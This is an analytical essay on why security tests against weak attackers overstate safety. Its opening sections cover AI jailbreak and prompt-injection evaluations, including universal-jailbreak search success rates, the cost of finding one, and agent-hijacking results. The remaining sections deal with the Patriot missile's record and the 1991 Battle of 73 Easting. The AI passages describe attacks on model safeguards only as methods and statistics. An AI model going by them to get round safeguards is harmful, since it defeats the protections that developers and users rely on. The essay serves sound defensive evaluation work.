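# Why safety evidence gathered against weak adversaries misleads about strong ones

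## What a test against one opponent says about another

Security testing checks whether a system keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. Armies fly drones at their own air defences, and AI companies pay people to try to get forbidden answers out of chatbots. Failed attacks show only that the system resisted the attackers who tried, but owners tend to conclude that it is safe against all attackers. Military history has examples of first results that looked too good, and AI developers are now finding their own. The US Army, for instance, revised its success rates for the Patriot missile downward after the 1991 Gulf War.

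In the 1990s software companies often offered a prize to anyone who could break their firewall or cipher, and called the product secure when nobody collected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, compared this to offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his house and steals a book. If the book is still there when the contest ends, perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer, or perhaps one got in and decided to come back when there was something better to steal.

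If one attack fails, other attackers with about the same skill, time, tools and method will probably fail too. To extend that conclusion to an attacker who differs in any of these respects, the system's owner needs a separate argument that the difference doesn't matter, and usually nobody has made one.

### Some terms

An adversary, or attacker, is a person, group or program that tries to make a system fail, whereas an ordinary user wants the system to do its job. A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system on behalf of its owner or a regulator to find its weaknesses.

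Much of the recent evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers give these models safeguards meant to stop them from giving harmful help, such as training to refuse certain requests or a filter that checks their answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

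Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of attempted goals) in which the attacker succeeds. The number means little without a description of the attacker. In a static test, the testers run a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

Even a static test can show that good behaviour with ordinary requests is weak evidence of good behaviour under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 requests from eleven areas of harm, first in plain words and then wrapped in jailbreaks. The models gave unsafe answers 11.08% of the time to the plain versions and 18.65% of the time under attack. The attacks were all single messages of known types, so the second figure applies only to an attacker limited to those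 methods. Three of the larger models gave *fewer* unsafe answers under attack, and Maple and colleagues don't know why. These models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. A model that rejects whatever looks like a jailbreak would do very well against familiar attacks but couldn't be relied on against an unfamiliar one.

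### Four ways for a test opponent to be weak

Adversary strength means an attacker's skill, effort, access to the system and freedom to adapt, taken together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official US classification of attacks on AI, published by the standards institute NIST, similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge, among other things. The parts of adversary strength are worth assessing separately because a test can give attackers a lot of one and little of another. For example, a red team might spend a thousand hours attacking a chatbot but see only its replies.

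Testing with an unskilled attacker can reveal where a model is weak but badly underestimate how weak it is. Testers at the research organisation FAR.AI combined jailbreak components from a set of 67, either at random or with experts choosing. Against the model Grok 4.5, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many harmful requests) in 63 of 1,000 random combinations, or about 6%, and in 385 of 500 expert ones, or 77%. The random search still helped identify the weaker subject areas. Across the areas in which they tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods' success rates rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Neither method found a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Timm and colleagues say this "does not guarantee security", and they had left out every attack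 that adapts to the model's responses.

An attacker's effort includes time, money and the number of tries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran prompt injections against an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with twenty-five. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, twenty-five tries would almost always have succeeded. The lower figure of 80% means that some attacks hardly ever work, while others work if the attacker keeps trying. When an attack fails in a test that allows only one try, the result can't show which kind it is.

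Access is what the attacker can see and manipulate. Schneier recounts that in the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize for decrypting it. Nobody won, but cryptographers working without the contest's restrictions have broken the cipher repeatedly. For language models, access ranges from seeing only the finished answers to having the model itself and being able to calculate how each change to the input affects the output.

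A strong opponent may also have the chance to adapt its attacks to the target. CAISI's agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 that resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that red teamers wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks weren't just fitted to the test tasks, because the red teamers had developed them on a different set, and they also worked in three simulated workplaces for which nobody had designed them. Adaptation may not explain the whole increase, since the red team also brought skill and working time. Nasr and colleagues saw the same pattern when they retested twelve published defences.

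### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is how a system does across the conditions it will meet, weighted by how often it meets them. It is a fair guide to how a bridge will do in future storms, because storms don't target its weak points. Worst-case performance is how a system does under the conditions that hurt it most. Those conditions may be rare in nature, but an adversary looks for them and, having found them once, can bring them about repeatedly.

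Suppose that a company tests a new filter with 1,000 attempts to get past it. The numbers are invented.

| Attacker | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual prober, trying a few phrasings | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Copyist, using published jailbreaks | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Adaptive attacker | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6% |

The filter stops more than 97% of attempts, and the company could truthfully advertise that. But anyone who badly wants what the filter guards will become an adaptive attacker or hire one, and will succeed four times out of five. The outcome therefore depends on the worst row, which barely affects the average. Without the adaptive attacker, the attackers' overall success rate would have been 1.8%, so a company that never recruited one would have published nearly the same figure.

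Averaging over an attacker's goals also misleads. CAISI's 57% average success rate combined tasks as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program on the user's computer. The attack often succeeded at running the malicious program, but readers couldn't tell that from the average.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the distinction into mathematics for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Write ℓ(x, y) for the size of the classifier's error on a picture x whose correct label is y. Ordinary testing estimates the expected risk,

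E[ ℓ(x, y) ],

which is the average error over pictures as they naturally come. The adversarial risk is

E[ max ℓ(x′, y) ],

where for each picture the attacker may substitute the most damaging altered version x′ within some small distance of x. There is still an average over pictures, but inside it sits a maximum, and a maximum is much harder to measure. For the expected risk it is often enough to sample a few hundred or a few thousand cases and take the mean. No such shortcut exists for the worst case, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out, because somebody has to go and find it. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), a guide for defence testing, recommends reporting both figures, even where an attack seems unlikely, since the search for the worst case may expose weaknesses that random disturbances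 miss.

### Why more of the same testing does not help

Every test also has sampling error, because chance affects the results of a limited number of trials. Without its adaptive attacker, the invented company records 18 successes in 990 attempts, which puts the true success rate for that mix of casual probers and copyists somewhere between 1% and 3%. A hundred times as many attempts would narrow the range to between 1.7% and 1.9%, but the company would know no more about the adaptive attacker, who succeeds 80% of the time.

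Uesato and colleagues describe a score against one chosen attacker as biased. The average error on a test set may come out too high or too low, but such misses shrink as the test grows. An attacker can at best find the most damaging input, so a score against it can only err by making the system look safer than it is. They call this gap the model's "obscurity" to that attacker, and it can be large. One defence had kept a classifier's accuracy at 75% under the attacks in its original evaluation, but a stronger search cut that to below 10%. Another defence, tested on the same set of images, had originally scored 47%, and the stronger search lowered that only slightly. The original scores therefore favoured the less robust defence.

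They therefore advise testers, who cannot establish directly that a model has no damaging inputs, to ask whether the test would have found such inputs if they existed. Schneier put a similar question more bluntly about cracking contests, asking whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a cipher have done 1,000 hours of analysis or have all tried the same things.

More random testing would expose very rare failures in principle, but the number of trials needed is impractical. According to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), showing by random trials that a failure rate is below a small number ε takes at least 1/ε trials, so a claim of less than one failure in 100 million miles needs at least 100 million miles of driving. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. An adversary who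 can work out what triggers the fault can cause it deliberately.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers answered part of this problem well before computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the translation republished by Gantmann and Akhawe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The modern version, as Petitcolas (2023) defines it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that security must rest on the choice of keys alone, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. They don't have to publish the design.

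Keys are exempt because their owner can change them after a leak, which a builder can rarely do with a whole system. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, and they likewise allow a defence to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

A defence that holds against an attacker who knows how it works will also hold against the same attacker without that knowledge, but the reverse does not follow. Real attackers often lack that knowledge. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon conceded that codebreakers may start out ignorant of the system, but he assumed an informed enemy anyway. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the users of a system must expect the enemy to find out how it works eventually.

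Kerckhoffs's principle has testers assume that the attacker knows the system's design, which provides much of the opportunity to adapt. It doesn't ensure that the attacker is skilled or tries hard, so an unskilled red team can have the full design and still find nothing. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning a claim that *no* attack works. The most testers can do to support that claim is to try as hard as they know how to break the system and fail.

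Researchers disagree about how much effort a test should allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power, and would not call a defence secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that real attackers have limited budgets. If one model is broken on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a ten-attempt test gives a 100% attack success rate for both, although the second takes ten times as many attempts. They would rather measure the work factor, the effort needed to break a system. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats worst-case results as a complement to tests under realistic attacks. It is fair to consider attackers' budgets, but a limited budget only protects a system that is expensive to break. Timm and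 colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search at about $58.

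## The Patriot missile, from the 1991 Gulf War to Ukraine

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and launchers for guided missiles. When the US Army issued it to units in Germany in 1985, it could shoot down only aircraft. In January 1991 crews in Saudi Arabia and Israel began firing it at Iraqi ballistic missiles, which climb under rocket power and then fall on their targets at several times the speed of sound. No army had used a defence against ballistic missiles in combat before, and for some weeks Patriot seemed to work almost perfectly.

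### What the Army tested it against

The Army had upgraded Patriot twice to counter ballistic missiles. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, described both upgrades to Congress on behalf of its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The first, PAC-1, changed the software so that Patriot could track certain Soviet short-range missiles. It let a battery defend itself but could not destroy an incoming warhead, so the Army developed PAC-2, which had a faster fuse and threw out heavier metal fragments.

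The targets in the early trials were American missiles. According to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, part of a US Army history of the war, a Patriot hit a Lance, a short-range missile, in 1986. The hit was enough to knock a missile off course but probably not to destroy its warhead. In 1987 a Patriot intercepted another Patriot that engineers had set up to behave like a recent tactical missile. By the Army's account, all of PAC-2's engineering tests against missile targets succeeded. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a review for Congress's research service, found that the Army later relied on these tests when it assessed Patriot's performance in the war. The Army's scorers assumed that Patriot could be expected to destroy Iraqi missiles because it had destroyed the targets on the range.

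### The missile that fell apart

Iraq fired the Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud that Iraqi engineers had altered to fly about 600 km, twice its original range. They had lengthened the fuel tanks and cut the warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg. The altered Scud flew at 2.0 to 2.2 km per second, while the Soviet missile that Patriot's designers had planned for flew at 1.6 to 1.8. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage the faster missile at all, according to Davis. The Army and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, changed the software in less than a week. They had only three PAC-2 missiles at the time and built hundreds more before the fighting started.

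That solved the problem of speed, but the altered Scuds also tended to break up on the way down. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues give several likely reasons in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). The missile re-entered the atmosphere faster than the original Scud, so the air pressed on it much harder, and its longer body and lighter warhead had shifted its centre of gravity backwards, making it less stable. The warhead usually kept falling ahead of a stream of wreckage, often in a corkscrew. Because the wreckage also showed up on radar, five Scuds could look like fifteen to a Patriot crew.

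Iraq's missiles were so badly built that they broke up in flight, and the debris acted as accidental decoys. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the committee that Israeli experts had found that Patriot could not distinguish a warhead from debris and that its fuse was ineffective at the speed at which the two missiles approached each other. The Army and Raytheon rewrote the software again during the war to cope with the break-up.

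### What each percentage counts

Official claims of the Patriot's success rate started at 100% during the war and fell for more than a year afterwards. Sullivan and colleagues, physicists who began their review for the American Physical Society, worked out where the later figures came from. Most are percentages of the roughly 44 Scuds, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, that the Army counted as "engaged". Each Scud counts once, however many Patriots the Army fired at it. The exact number of Scuds is secret, and 44 may be off by about two.

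| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | March 1991 | Scuds that Patriot had intercepted, according to an Army official: 45 of the 47 fired at |
| 69% | May 1991 | Engaged Scuds that the Army scored as successes: 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, combined |
| 59% | April 1992 | The same after a second study: 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel, or about 26 of 44 |
| 25% | April 1992 | Engaged Scuds whose warheads the Army had "high confidence" it had destroyed or disabled: about 11 of 44 |
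| 9% | September 1992 | Engaged Scuds for which the GAO found strong evidence of such a kill: about 4 of 44 |

The Army could count a success even if the warhead was not destroyed. Of the 26 successes behind the 59%, 22 were warheads that the Army believed Patriot had destroyed or disabled, and four were "mission kills". In two of those four, the Scud had supposedly changed course, and in the other two its warhead had exploded with reduced force.

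The 9% figure comes from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a second report with the same main title as Davis's testimony. It is the share of cases with good evidence that Patriot destroyed a warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. For another 16% the evidence was weaker, for example radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. People often quote the 9% as Patriot's real success rate, but it isn't, because Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving proof. The GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to say how well the system had performed.

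### How the Army scored a kill

The first source of error was Patriot's own computer. A Patriot has to explode within a few metres of a warhead to have a good chance of destroying it, but its fuse could go off at up to six times that distance and the computer would still record a probable kill. Patriots that missed altogether destroyed themselves in mid-air, so crews and television viewers saw an explosion either way.

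After the war the Army also used damage on the ground to assess Patriot's performance. One of its two main sources was a draft report by its Ballistic Research Laboratory, whose author assumed that Patriot had destroyed a Scud's warhead in the air unless somebody had found warhead damage on the ground. Davis called the assumption improper because some units had never searched for damage. The report covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It relied on the work of one engineer, who spent 24 days there in February and March 1991 and reached each site days or weeks after the impact. By then, troops or residents had often filled the crater and removed the debris. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

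The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues informed. In several cases, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than there were incoming missiles.

Under the laboratory's rule, a warhead that exploded in empty desert counted as a kill if nobody went to look. Hildreth thought the rule might be reasonable for a dense city, where an explosion is hard to overlook. But about a fifth of the warheads claimed as kills could have come down in open or thinly populated country. Some warheads were also duds. Scorers took a Scud's breaking up and failing to explode as a sign of a successful interception, but the House committee noted that some Scuds did this when nobody had fired a Patriot at them.

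In its second study, the Army dropped the spreadsheet, added other ground reports to the laboratory's, and arrived at 59%. Patriot's own programme office and related Army offices still did the scoring, and Raytheon received $520,000 for supporting analysis. Sullivan and colleagues consider it a mistake to let only the office that buys a weapon and the company that makes it judge the weapon's record. Here those judges also followed a rule that counted missing evidence as success, the same inference Schneier criticised in cracking contests.

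### What the television cameras recorded

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, first questioned the official figures in an article about damage in Israel. The damage had been greater after Patriot arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate. Robert Stein, an engineer at Raytheon, published a rebuttal in the same journal. Postol answered him, then turned to footage that television crews had shot from hotel roofs.

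In that footage he found about 25 clear misses and one hit, and the hit may have been on a fuel tank. Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, compared this with the 80% success rate claimed for Saudi Arabia. Crews fired about three Patriots at each Scud. If each Patriot has a probability p of hitting, the chance that at least one of three hits is

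1 − (1 − p)³.

If three Patriots were fired at each Scud, each Patriot would need about a 42% chance of hitting for 80% of the Scuds to be stopped. Roughly two in five of the filmed attempts should then have been hits. Postol put the odds against seeing only one hit in 26 attempts at more than 60,000 to 1. If Patriot had stopped 40% of the Scuds, the odds against would still have been about 17 to 1. The calculation treats the clips as a random sample and each shot as independent of the others. Independence is doubtful, since three Patriots may all chase the same piece of wreckage.

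Postol's later work with his MIT colleague George Lewis needed neither assumption. A television camera takes 30 frames a second, and a Scud at the height of a typical interception falls up to about 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol used that distance as a scale and called an attempt a clear miss only if the Patriot's fireball first appeared at least three times that far from the warhead, far outside the 5 to 10 metres within which the fragments are dangerous. Of 32 attempts, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight the fireball covered the warhead, so they followed the falling object and looked for a flash or damage on the ground. Including further clips that showed only the outcome, they scored 29 engagements, two of which may be duplicates. They found no destroyed warheads and counted 28 failures and one case that may have fallen outside the defended area.

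Sullivan and colleagues showed that the two sides couldn't both be right, even without seeing the Army's secret scores for individual Scuds. A 59% success rate against 44 Scuds means 18 failures. Lewis and Postol had at least 26 failures on film, so the two counts conflict even if Patriot stopped every Scud that the cameras missed.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, objected that such a slow camera would nearly always catch the explosion after the Scud had moved on, making a clean hit look like a miss. He is right about misses of a few tens of metres, but most of the filmed misses were far larger. He also suspected that many of the ground flashes weren't exploding warheads and that the bright object at the front might be some other part of the Scud. Sullivan and colleagues replied that the object reached the ground in about 12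 seconds, roughly the time a warhead would take, while an empty tank would take 25 to 50. However, they had not measured the tapes themselves, and one of the six, O'Dean Judd, still had reservations about whether the bright object was the warhead.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, argued from common sense that Scud warheads exploding in inhabited areas would have caused devastation, and there was little. But damage in Israel did not drop once Patriot arrived, which weakens his argument.

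The GAO had rejected the Army's proof of success, but it did not accept Postol's proof of failure either. *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), a GAO letter to a member of Congress, reported that experts thought the videos could not show how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed, because the frame rate was slow, the images lacked depth and broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. But the GAO did not do a technical review of the videos. Sullivan and colleagues did examine Postol's method in detail and found that it allowed for the limits of the cameras, so their judgement deserves more weight. Patriot's true success rate in 1991 is unknown, but it was very probably far below 59%. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had stopped at most one Scud over Israel. Postol did not think the Scuds were easy targets, and said that before the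 war he might have considered 10% "a pretty good performance".

### Patriot against the Iskander

Engineers have since given Patriot a new interceptor, the PAC-3, which rams the incoming warhead instead of exploding near it. In Ukraine, Patriot faces the Iskander-M, Russia's main ground-launched ballistic missile, and Ukraine's air force says it has no other system that can stop one. RUSI's *Iskander*, a study of interception data by two researchers at a London defence institute, shows that the upgraded Patriot could stop the missile. In some months crews in areas with a Patriot battery shot down virtually every Iskander, but by 2025 there were no such months.

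Between September 2022 and 24 October 2025, Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals (a similar missile launched from aircraft), and Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24%. This average is a poor measure of Patriot's performance, because Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries and many of the missiles fell where there was none. Results also varied widely between attacks. Ukraine intercepted no missiles in 273 of the 345 attacks, and most or all of them in 18.

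The interception figures for 2026 come from several sources and don't all count the same thing. Ракурс's *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет*, a Ukrainian news report, cites NATO data for May. *Міноборони*, from Радіо Свобода (Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service), gives a much higher figure for June from Ukraine's defence ministry. For the autumn, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) combines air force counts of interceptions with a research group's estimate of launches.

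| Period | Missiles counted | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Iskanders, in areas with Patriot | 15% |
| Start of 2025 to summer | Iskanders and North Korean KN-23s, whole country | 20 of 128 (15.6%) |
| June to September 2025 | The same | 67 of 179 (37.4%) |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | Iskanders | 14 of 78 (17.9%) |
| May 2026 | Ballistic missiles | 17% |
| June 2026 | Ballistic missiles | 40% |
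| September to November 2026 | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 26 of an estimated 331 (8%) |

*How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) gives an interception rate of 7% for October 2026 alone. Ukraine did better on some nights in between. On 27 August it shot down seven Iskanders or KN-23s, which *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (Militarnyi, 2026) treated as a return to its earlier performance.

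### Has the missile changed, or has Ukraine run out of interceptors?

Reports in 2025 blamed the decline on a Russian software upgrade that helped the Iskander manoeuvre in its last seconds. That would be a countermeasure, a change an opponent makes to defeat a particular weapon or defence. RUSI's researchers considered three things the Russians might have done but did not settle on one.

The Russians may be firing the Iskander missile on a steeper path. It would then come down faster and have more force available for sharp turns, since that force grows with the square of the speed. However, the PAC-3 interceptor has already hit test targets that fall faster than any Iskander. The older PAC-2, which Ukraine also uses, may cope less well with sharp turns.

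Better decoys would fit the reports of new software more closely. The Iskander can release six decoys, and Russia seems to have used them less for a time, perhaps because the PAC-3's radar could pick out the real warhead. To fool that radar, Russian engineers would probably need to know something about how it processes signals. RUSI found the idea plausible but had no concrete evidence for it.

RUSI was least convinced by the third possibility, that Russia overwhelms the defence by firing many missiles at once. Ukraine had faced large salvos since the start of the war, and by some readings of the data it intercepted a larger share of Iskanders when Russia fired more of them at once.

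By 2026 a shortage of interceptors was a simpler explanation. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) reports that the US-Israeli war with Iran had made the shortage worse. In the autumn the Pentagon was also holding back about 60 interceptors that Ukraine expected, and President Zelenskyy said that only 12 Patriot missiles a month were arriving. The estimated 331 launches in 83 days work out at about 120 a month. If Ukraine had had no other stocks and every new interceptor had hit, it would have stopped only about 10%. So the 8% interception rate for autumn 2026 is very weak evidence about whether a Patriot can hit an Iskander, since even an excellent system with so few interceptors would have stopped about the same share.

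The shortage is partly a result of the opponent's strength, because Russia worsens it by sending drones, cruise missiles and decoys along with the ballistic missiles. But the shortage weakens any claim that the 2026 figures prove a Russian technical success. The 15% figure for Patriot-defended areas in 2024 is better evidence of one, although RUSI does not separate attacks that faced a loaded launcher from those that didn't.

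Iraq's missiles broke apart in flight, which no test target had done, and so accidentally exposed a gap that years of successful tests had missed. Russia has had years to watch Patriot at work and good reason to change its missiles in response. If it has done so, the PAC-3's success against faster test targets was a poor guide to how it would perform against the Iskander, because testers can plan for speed but can't fly a target with decoy software that the other side hasn't written yet.

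## The one-sided ground war of 1991 and what a better opponent would have changed

Unlike Patriot's record in the Gulf War, the outcome of the ground war is not in dispute, but analysts still argue about why the American-led Coalition won so easily. In less than six weeks of bombing and ground fighting, its 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) puts Coalition losses at 240 dead, or fewer than one soldier in 3,000. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) gives 292 dead, or about one in 2,700. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, also a lopsided victory, was more than ten times as high.

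Almost everyone had expected far more American casualties. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* lists the main predictions. In December 1990 military medical staff reportedly told the defence secretary to expect 20,000 American casualties, including 7,000 dead. The political scientist Barry Posen used casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 to predict 4,000 to 10,000 casualties. Joshua Epstein used a mathematical model of combat and predicted between 1,049 and 4,136 dead. The actual American death toll was 148. According to Biddle, most published forecasts were too high by more than a factor of ten, and the best was off by a factor of three. The press credited the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who had predicted fewer than 1,000 American dead. He used no model but considered how much better the Coalition's troops were than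 Iraq's.

After the war, American planners sized their forces for another war like it, tested new weapons in simulated Gulf Wars, and judged acceptable casualties by the losses of 1991. Many came to believe in a "revolution in military affairs", in which precision strikes and better information would decide wars and armoured breakthroughs would disappear. China's army also drew lessons mainly about technology and joint operations, according to The Diplomat. Biddle thought that using the 1991 war as a standard could mislead planners in both directions, because a force big enough to beat Iraq might be dangerously small against a skilled enemy and bigger than necessary against another unskilled one.

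### The Battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February 1991, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment were driving east across the Iraqi desert in a sandstorm. Their job was to find the Republican Guard, Iraq's best soldiers, and hold them in place for the heavier divisions behind. At about 4 p.m. they ran into a Guard brigade near 73 Easting, the north-south map line that gave the battle its name.

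Captain H.R. McMaster, who commanded the leading troop, attacked at once with nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradleys, which are lighter armoured vehicles with anti-tank missiles. In about 40 minutes his troop hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The neighbouring troops did much the same. By the end of the fighting, which included an Iraqi counterattack after dark, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men killed or wounded. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. The Americans lost a second Bradley, apparently to friendly fire.

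The attackers were outnumbered. Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, counted 65 American tanks and Bradleys against 91 Iraqi armoured fighting vehicles. But the American vehicles had thermal sights, which detect heat and worked at 1,500 metres or more, while a crew with ordinary sights could usually see no further than 400 to 600 metres in the storm. The regiment's gunners were also very accurate, hitting with 182 of their 215 shots.

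### Good weapons and a bad defence

Most commentators attributed the victory to American technology, and a minority attributed it to Iraqi weakness. Biddle found evidence that neither explanation was enough on its own.

Better weapons alone don't explain the one-sided result. The US Marines fought mainly with 1960s tanks, most of them without thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the better-equipped Army. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1s have fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident opposing force that plays an army with T-72s, and the opposing force almost always wins.

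Iraqi weakness doesn't explain the Coalition's low losses either. Many conscripts at the border surrendered, but the Republican Guard fought. American crews at 73 Easting reported small-arms fire rattling off their vehicles, so Iraqi soldiers were still shooting from a few hundred metres away. Somewhere between 600 and 2,000 Iraqi tanks resisted the ground attack. The Iraqis were certainly unskilled, but the Israelis in 1967 and the British in North Africa in 1941 also attacked unskilled opponents, and both lost soldiers at ten or more times the Coalition's rate.

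Biddle argued that the two causes worked together, with Iraqi errors allowing the new weapons "to perform at proving-ground effectiveness levels". On a proving ground the targets stand in the open and don't shoot back, and the Guard came surprisingly close to that. Rochlin and Demchak, reviewing the lessons people drew from the war, mention early critics who thought most of it had looked like a structured training exercise.

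Two of the Guard's errors matter most for what follows. The Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. On flat desert the piles were visible from thousands of metres away, and they barely slowed a tank round. The Guard's forward observation posts also failed to warn the main position that the Americans were coming. This was worse than usual because weeks of bombing had taught crews to stay out of their tanks, and when the first rounds exploded, many assumed it was an air raid and ran for the shelters. One captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when "the turret of the tank next to him blew off". In one sector, the Americans noticed no return fire until 18 minutes after first contact with the main Iraqi line.

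### Fighting the battle again

Nobody can rerun a war against a better enemy, but the Battle of 73 Easting was unusually well documented. Investigators surveyed the battlefield right after the fighting, gathered the records and interviewed participants. They then built an animated computer reconstruction and corrected it where participants said it was wrong.

Christenson and Zirkle, who like Biddle worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, then entered the data into Janus, an Army program that simulates a battle vehicle by vehicle and determines the result of each shot partly by chance. They put the Iraqi vehicles within about five metres of their actual positions, added 21 empty sand positions, and sent the American vehicles along their historical routes. They expected to have to adjust the program to keep American losses down to the real level, but the losses came out about right without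 any adjustment.

In their simulation of the battle, they first turned all the Iraqi vehicles to face the American attack, since many had been pointing 20 to 60 degrees away from it. This made little difference. In clear weather, where ordinary sights worked nearly as well as thermal ones, the two sides lost about the same number of vehicles. When they brought back the storm but gave the Iraqis thermal sights too, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every Iraqi one. When the Iraqis had thermal sights and also faced the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 vehicles on average. So facing the right way helped the Iraqi crews a great deal, but only if they could see the enemy.

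Biddle used the same battle to test his theory. He varied the two Iraqi errors and two American advantages: thermal sights and air supremacy. Coalition aircraft could fly over the area unopposed, which kept the Iraqi crews out of their tanks. In one run he also made the Americans less skilled by splitting their formation into small groups that arrived one after another.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
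|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
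| Thermal sights and air supremacy, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

With both errors corrected and the weapons unchanged, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Taking away American technology while leaving the Iraqi errors in place also raised American losses. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) reports an increase of about tenfold. In the individual runs, losses rose eightfold without thermal sights and twentyfold without either thermal sights or air supremacy.

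Good positions and a warning did so much because each cancelled an American advantage. A properly dug-in tank waits below ground level with only the commander's hatch showing, and moves up to fire when the commander sees a target. In the storm he would see nothing until the Americans were close. Until then the Americans would have nothing to shoot at, so their extra 1,600 metres of vision would be wasted. A warning gets the crews back into their tanks in time, which cancels the effect of air supremacy.

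If the Iraqis had corrected only one of their two errors, the Americans would still have won easily. They could have destroyed fully manned but poorly hidden tanks from beyond the range of Iraqi sights, or driven right up to well-hidden tanks that had nobody ready inside.

### Why the credit cannot be divided

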